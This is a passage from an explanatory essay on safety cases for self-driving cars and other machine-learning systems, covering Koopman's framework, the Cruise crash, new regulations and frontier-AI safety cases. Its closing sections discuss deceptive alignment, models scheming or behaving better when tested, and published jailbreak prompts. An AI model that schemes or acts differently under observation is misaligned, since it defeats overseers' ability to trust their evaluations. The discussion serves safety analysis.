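They therefore propose that a developer may deploy without conclusive proof if it meets four conditions, which they call a positive trust balance:

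1. It has tested and analysed the car as far as is practicable, and the results support an expectation that the car will be safe enough.
2. It has followed established engineering practice, including the older safety standards for conventional software.
3. It monitors the cars in service, investigates near misses and fixes the causes before people are hurt.
4. It has an open safety culture, in which staff report bad news and managers act on it.

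The rule accepts less certainty at launch in return for stricter monitoring afterwards. Koopman and Wagner say a developer must not launch a car it suspects is unsafe and rely on later updates to fix it. Other road users still bear the remaining uncertainty without having agreed to it. Small pilot fleets reduce their exposure, but the developer must expect the car to be safe before the first one goes on the road.

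The fourth condition is the hardest for an outsider to check, and the other three depend on it, because monitoring cannot protect the public if the people who receive the information do not act on it. By the time Cruise met regulators and the press after its crash, more than 100 people at the company, including the chief executive, knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise left this out of its first two written reports to the federal road-safety regulator. It also kept its fleet running, because its chief executive regarded the crash as an extremely rare event and pointed to the cars' overall record. California suspended its permits on 24 October.

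### Objections

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount contrary evidence. She wants engineers to try to show that a system is unsafe, because they are then more likely to find the dangers.

Koopman's approach makes wishful thinking easier to catch but does not remove the reason for it. The prompts in UL 4600 make developers consider hazards they might prefer to ignore. The independent assessor looks for evidence against the claims, and the indicators can provide it. Koopman, Kane and Black also wrote that dismissing a fault as "unrealistic" without data is a defect in a safety argument, four years before Cruise's staff used the word. But the developer still writes the case, usually pays the assessor and chooses many of the thresholds.

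The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which should have identified the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. It also found that they had treated the safety case as paperwork. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open.

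The Nimrod accident is strong evidence that a thick safety case can give false reassurance. It also counts against relying on a good record, because everyone's confidence had come from the aircraft's long service. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, and to have the people who operate the aircraft do more of the work. UL 4600 runs to hundreds of pages, which fits awkwardly with that advice, although Koopman would reply that developers need to address only what matters for their car.

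Because UL 4600 sets no pass mark, conformance may also show very little. Two developers could both conform while accepting quite different risks to pedestrians, provided each argued its case properly. Koopman did not intend conformance to settle how much risk is acceptable. His later list of constraints is meant to address that question, but unless somebody outside the company sets them, the developer will be judging its vehicles by its own criteria.

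Waymo, whose crash record is the main evidence on the other side of the debate, also uses a safety case. In 2023 it published its method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, which considers hazards from the car's hardware and software, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. But Waymo has not published the full case and its evidence, so outsiders can check its crash figures much more easily than its safety argument.

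### Which governments require one

California now requires a safety case from companies that want to run cars without a safety driver. The rules it approved on 28 April 2026 also end disengagement reports, as Koopman had urged six years earlier. The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably and force a test driver to take over. They must also report hard braking and cars that get stuck in a traffic lane.

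The new measure leaves out routine takeovers, which made the old count hard to interpret, but it may also leave out some dangerous ones. The engineering report on the Cruise crash found no hardware or software failure, because the car had done what its design led it to do. If a test driver had stopped a similar car in time, the company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned, so it had nothing to report. If a driver lets a car run a red light at an empty intersection, that still doesn't produce a report of this kind, although police can now send the company a notice for a traffic violation.

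California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the last published draft of the testing rules, defines a safety case in nearly the same words as Koopman (2024), but it requires the developer to show the absence of unreasonable risk rather than that the car meets a set of constraints. Several of the 14 topics it lists relate directly to the Cruise crash, including how a car calls for remote help, how long the connection takes and what the company does after a collision.

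Companies submit a description of the safety case and its evidence, and the department may ask outside experts to review it. Companies don't have to submit all the underlying evidence, which the department considered too technical and voluminous. The department also dropped a proposal that companies report important changes to the safety case within ten business days. The rules don't prescribe UL 4600 or any other single standard.

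California also still requires a minimum number of test miles. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy. For heavy vehicles, each phase requires 500,000 miles. These distances ensure some experience on the road but prove little about safety. Based on the two San Francisco benchmarks discussed earlier, average human drivers would have a 71% to 94% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

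The United Nations' first global rules for fully driverless systems, adopted on 24 June 2026, also require a safety case. An official report of the March session, published by GlobalAutoRegs, said the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that one of the two texts, the global technical regulation, takes effect in a country only when that country adopts it through its own rule-making.

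The United States has no federal requirement for a safety case. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require developers to prepare one for each version of a self-driving system and make it available to regulators. The bill was still in committee in April, according to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). At a hearing on an earlier draft, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. In written testimony, Brooks (2026) added that the draft would let companies put cars into commercial service without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

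## What carries over to other machine-learning systems

Koopman's main argument against relying on test miles is arithmetical, and it applies to any system that a developer improves by running it, waiting for it to fail and fixing the fault.

Suppose 100 kinds of situation can surprise a self-driving car, and it meets each kind once per million miles on average. Another developer's car can be surprised by 100,000 kinds, but it meets each only once per billion miles on average. Both cars meet a surprise about every 10,000 miles, so their failure rates would not distinguish them. Each developer then drives a million miles and permanently fixes every kind of surprise the first time it appears.

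The formula for death-free miles applies here too: a kind of surprise with a rate of λ per mile stays hidden for m miles with probability e^(−λm). With n kinds, the rate of surprises left after testing is:

n × λ × e^(−λm)

The rate falls by about 63% for the short list, where λm is 1, and by about 0.1% for the long list, where λm is 0.001.

| | Short list (100 kinds) | Long list (100,000 kinds) |
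|---|---|---|
| Surprises before testing | One per 10,000 miles | One per 10,000 miles |
| Kinds found and fixed | About 63 | About 100 |
| Kinds remaining | About 37 | About 99,900 |
| Surprises after testing | One per 27,000 miles | One per 10,010 miles |

The developer with the long list fixes more faults but gets almost no improvement from doing so. Matching the 63% improvement would take a billion miles of driving, or about five years at the rate Waymo's fleet was driving in spring 2026, and the roads would change during that time.

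Koopman (2018) made the same point to a NASA workshop with larger numbers. He calls the long-list pattern a heavy tail, meaning each rare event is negligible but there are too many of them to ignore. He put a question mark after the phrase on one slide, and developers still have to measure how heavy the tail is. They could get some idea by logging surprises for a while before fixing any. Over a million miles, each car would log about 100 surprises. About 37 of those would be repeats for the car with the short list, but almost none would be for the car with the long list.

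The calculation treats each kind of surprise as unrelated, which is too pessimistic, since training a car on one flooded road should help it on others. It also assumes that every fix works, which is too optimistic. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, which trains the system as a whole, from sensor data to driving, and makes unwanted behavior hard to locate and remove.

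Developers can also test for rare events without waiting for them to happen at their natural rate. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes a test of a runway-detection system in which random simulation produced failures in 0.6% of samples. A search that concentrated on uncertain and failure-prone conditions produced failures in 57.2%, and the researchers then weighted each failure by how likely it was in normal operation. This method can save a great deal of testing, but it can only search situations that someone has built the simulator to represent.

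### Edge cases and remote assistants

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a car needs some way to notice when it is facing a surprise and to stay safe when it is. His recent work is largely about how robotaxi companies try to do this with human help.

He now defines an edge case as anything the training data covered too thinly, however ordinary it seems to a person. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. An edge case can also be a new combination of familiar things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let them cross and drive on, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to stay until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent training set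 contains people, poles and stop signs, but the car also has to learn what the combination means.

Koopman doubts that training will cover enough of these cases in the foreseeable future. Companies instead use remote assistants, people who look at a car's camera images and answer the questions it sends when its software is uncertain. He considers this design reasonable and thinks robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without it. If he is right, Waymo's crash record partly reflects the work of its remote assistants.

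For the arrangement to be safe, the car must detect when it needs help, and the assistant must understand the scene, including what happened before the call, and have enough time and control to resolve the problem. The company must also keep the assistants' mistakes rare, because the car often can't catch them.

In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A robotaxi sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the robotaxi drove past a stopped bus with its red lights on and stop signs out. Three human drivers passed the bus too, but the system failed even though the car had detected its own uncertainty and requested help.

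Getting a system to ask for help when it needs it may be harder still, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. Dietterich and a colleague trained an image classifier on six classes of object and then showed it four others. The network represented many of the new images as if they belonged to the six classes it was trained on. A car with that weakness would keep driving without calling for help. Koopman also wants companies to plan for a power cut or an earthquake, when hundreds of cars might need help at once.

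### The wider claims about embodied AI

Koopman's 2025 book extends these lessons to what he calls embodied AI, machine-learning systems that act in the physical world, such as household robots and smart medical devices. Koopman, in *Embodied AI Safety*, argues that anyone building them needs a basic grasp of four fields:

- **Safety engineering:** finding the ways a machine could hurt someone and reducing the risk of each. Software without a single bug can still make a machine do something dangerous.
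- **Security:** stopping attackers, since someone who takes control of a machine can undo its other protections.
- **Machine learning:** understanding that learned behaviour is statistical, whereas older safety methods expect software to do the same thing every time.
- **Human factors:** designing for people who react slowly, misunderstand things and make mistakes.

In an interview for the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Koopman attributed many of the robotaxi industry's problems to teams that were weak in one of the four. This is an experienced observer's judgment, and nobody has tested it by comparing teams.

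He also thinks that removing the human operator takes away more than physical control of the machine. Older safety standards assume that someone will refuse to use the machine in bad conditions, and the law assumes that someone can be negligent. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman illustrates the legal difficulty with the example of a trolley that steers itself along a fixed route. At first, a driver on board works the accelerator and brake. The company moves the driver to a remote office, replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons, and then has the software ask for help only when it can't tell whether a light is red. Finally, it renames the driver a "remote assistant" and says that the software makes all the driving decisions.

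Koopman would give a duty of care to any remote worker whose advice is very likely to change what a vehicle does in a way that affects safety. For example, a worker who presses "go" at a red light still sends a trolley into the intersection. If nobody is driving, an injured person can't sue for a driver's negligence and must bring a product-liability case, which Koopman says is more expensive and harder to win. Waymo says its assistants provide advice and do not directly control the cars. The same dispute could arise over a surgeon who guides a partly automated robot arm.

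*Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026), from a June 2026 conference, quotes Koopman as saying that there is "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety". The heavy tail is one reason to agree with him. Another is that a test can reveal a hazard only if somebody has decided what counts as failing, and that decision comes from hazard analysis.

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, has tried to apply some of this to an autonomous ferry. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) cite UL 4600 and adopt Koopman and Widen's view of safety as a set of constraints, which they extend to any complex system. They found that a single safety argument for the ferry was impractical because it needed too many claims and the companies supplying the parts did not necessarily want to show each other the details. They split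 the argument into contracts, each of which guarantees something if certain assumptions hold. For example, the route planner can guarantee that the ferry will keep clear of obstacles only if another component reports where all the obstacles are. Reviewers can then check each contract and whether one component's guarantees support the next one's assumptions.

### The National Academies report

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reaches a similar view of testing from the machine-learning side. Its committee, which included Dietterich, noted that the best image classifier got 97% of a standard test set right, whereas engineers commonly want safety-critical systems to have an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because the classifier's errors are counted per picture and targets that small usually refer to dangerous failures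 per hour. But the two error rates differ by a factor of 30 million, and the committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

The committee wants engineers to build systems that stay safe when a learned component is wrong. They might add radar and laser sensors, or have the component report its uncertainty so that the system can act more cautiously. The committee also wants systems to detect unfamiliar situations, so that developers can collect data on them and retrain. If the distribution of those situations has a heavy tail, retraining would have the same limit as any other test-and-patch method. Most of the safety would have to come from how the system behaves the first time it meets something new.

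The committee agrees with Koopman that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers work in separate cultures. But it left human factors and security, two of his four fields, outside its study, which is a large omission if remote assistants will handle the edge cases. It also did not focus on chatbots, although it judged that existing methods of mathematical verification could not scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

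### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Koopman's claims are about machines that act in the physical world. Other researchers have applied safety cases to general-purpose AI models, mostly to address catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024. It reasoned that tests showing what a model could not do were sufficient for existing models, because these were not capable enough to pose certain severe risks, but that much stronger models would need other arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argued that developers could already write rudimentary safety cases but would probably need research breakthroughs to write them for future systems.

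Researchers have since produced mainly sketches and templates of safety cases. One template sets out how to argue that a model cannot help with a serious cyberattack. A sketch covers "control", meaning safeguards that should prevent harm even if the model tries to cause it. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues present safety cases as a way for companies to act on the plans in their safety frameworks. According to Samadi's *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Google DeepMind's framework (version 3.1) includes safety cases among its procedures for dangerous capability levels, while Anthropic's voluntary policy (version 3.3) uses Risk Reports and external review.

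A commitment to write a safety case matters only if an inadequate case can stop a release. *Safety Cases Explained* argues that companies mostly run some tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and could release the model whatever the results.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), is the most detailed criticism from safety engineers. They found that the AI papers borrow the definition, vocabulary and diagrams of safety cases but mostly examine a finished model just before release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds at it is only one of the checks. They also point to a template that places test evidence directly under the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence is enough.

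Feakins and colleagues outline an alternative that starts from hazards and follows each one from training to use. For example, a developer might find that it cannot remove everything relevant to chemical or biological weapons from its training data. It would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because refusals sometimes fail, and record who accepted the remaining risk. A reviewer could see the developer's choices, but the outline doesn't include a method for estimating the remaining risk, which is the difficult part.

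### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Tying each claim to evidence seems to work for a chatbot as well as for a car, and so does checking claims after release, at least in principle. A developer could treat one confirmed case of its model giving someone working instructions for a biological weapon as proof that a claim in the safety case was false, much like a safety performance indicator with a threshold of zero. But such a case is harder to detect than a collision, which a robotaxi's sensors usually register. A dangerous answer can look like help with chemistry homework, and any harm happens later and elsewhere. If people can download the model and run it themselves, the developer may not see its answers at all.

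The operating domain is harder to transfer. The National Academies committee explained that the environment of a model such as GPT is hard to characterise because the model can produce text on almost any topic. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, write that traditional safety cases also rely on stable designs and known ways of failing. Their paper offers templates for models that change after release and for tests with no known right answer. A developer can avoid part of the problem by arguing that a model is incapable of some harm in any setting, but that argument no longer holds once a model becomes capable of it.

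A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could go through a billion conversations in days, so its developer would see rare failures much sooner than a carmaker would. But the formula for rare surprises assumes that they arrive by chance, and people deliberately look for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Once somebody publishes such a prompt, anyone can use it to cause a failure that used to occur once in a billion conversations.

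There isn't always a human baseline either. For example, nobody knows how often a human assistant helps a stranger build a weapon. Some of the AI papers define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can wait for enough of those to calculate a rate, so the safety case has to rest on near misses and on reasoning about events that have never happened. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goals becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches such a threshold, though a safety engineer would normally list it as a hazard well before that.

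The biggest difference from cars may be that a model can behave differently when someone is testing it. One of the hazards that Feakins and colleagues analyse is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing such aims, from over 10% to under 1%. If the models recognised the tests, some of that improvement might only be better behaviour under observation. Every calculation from test miles assumes that later miles will resemble them, and a car doesn't drive more carefully because someone is testing it. If a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, a thousand more tests of the same kind might add very little evidence.

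Methods for making software models safe may not transfer well to robots either. *Open questions in physical AI safety* argues that developers of digital systems rely on isolated test environments, trial runs and the ability to undo mistakes, which are less dependable when a model controls a machine. A robot can't undo a collision, and a simulation only approximates the room it will work in. The essay also treats keeping robots from bumping into people as a solved problem, and says that the model's decisions are still unguarded. These two problems are hard to separate in robotaxis. The Cruise car dragged a woman along the road because its software had decided to pull over.
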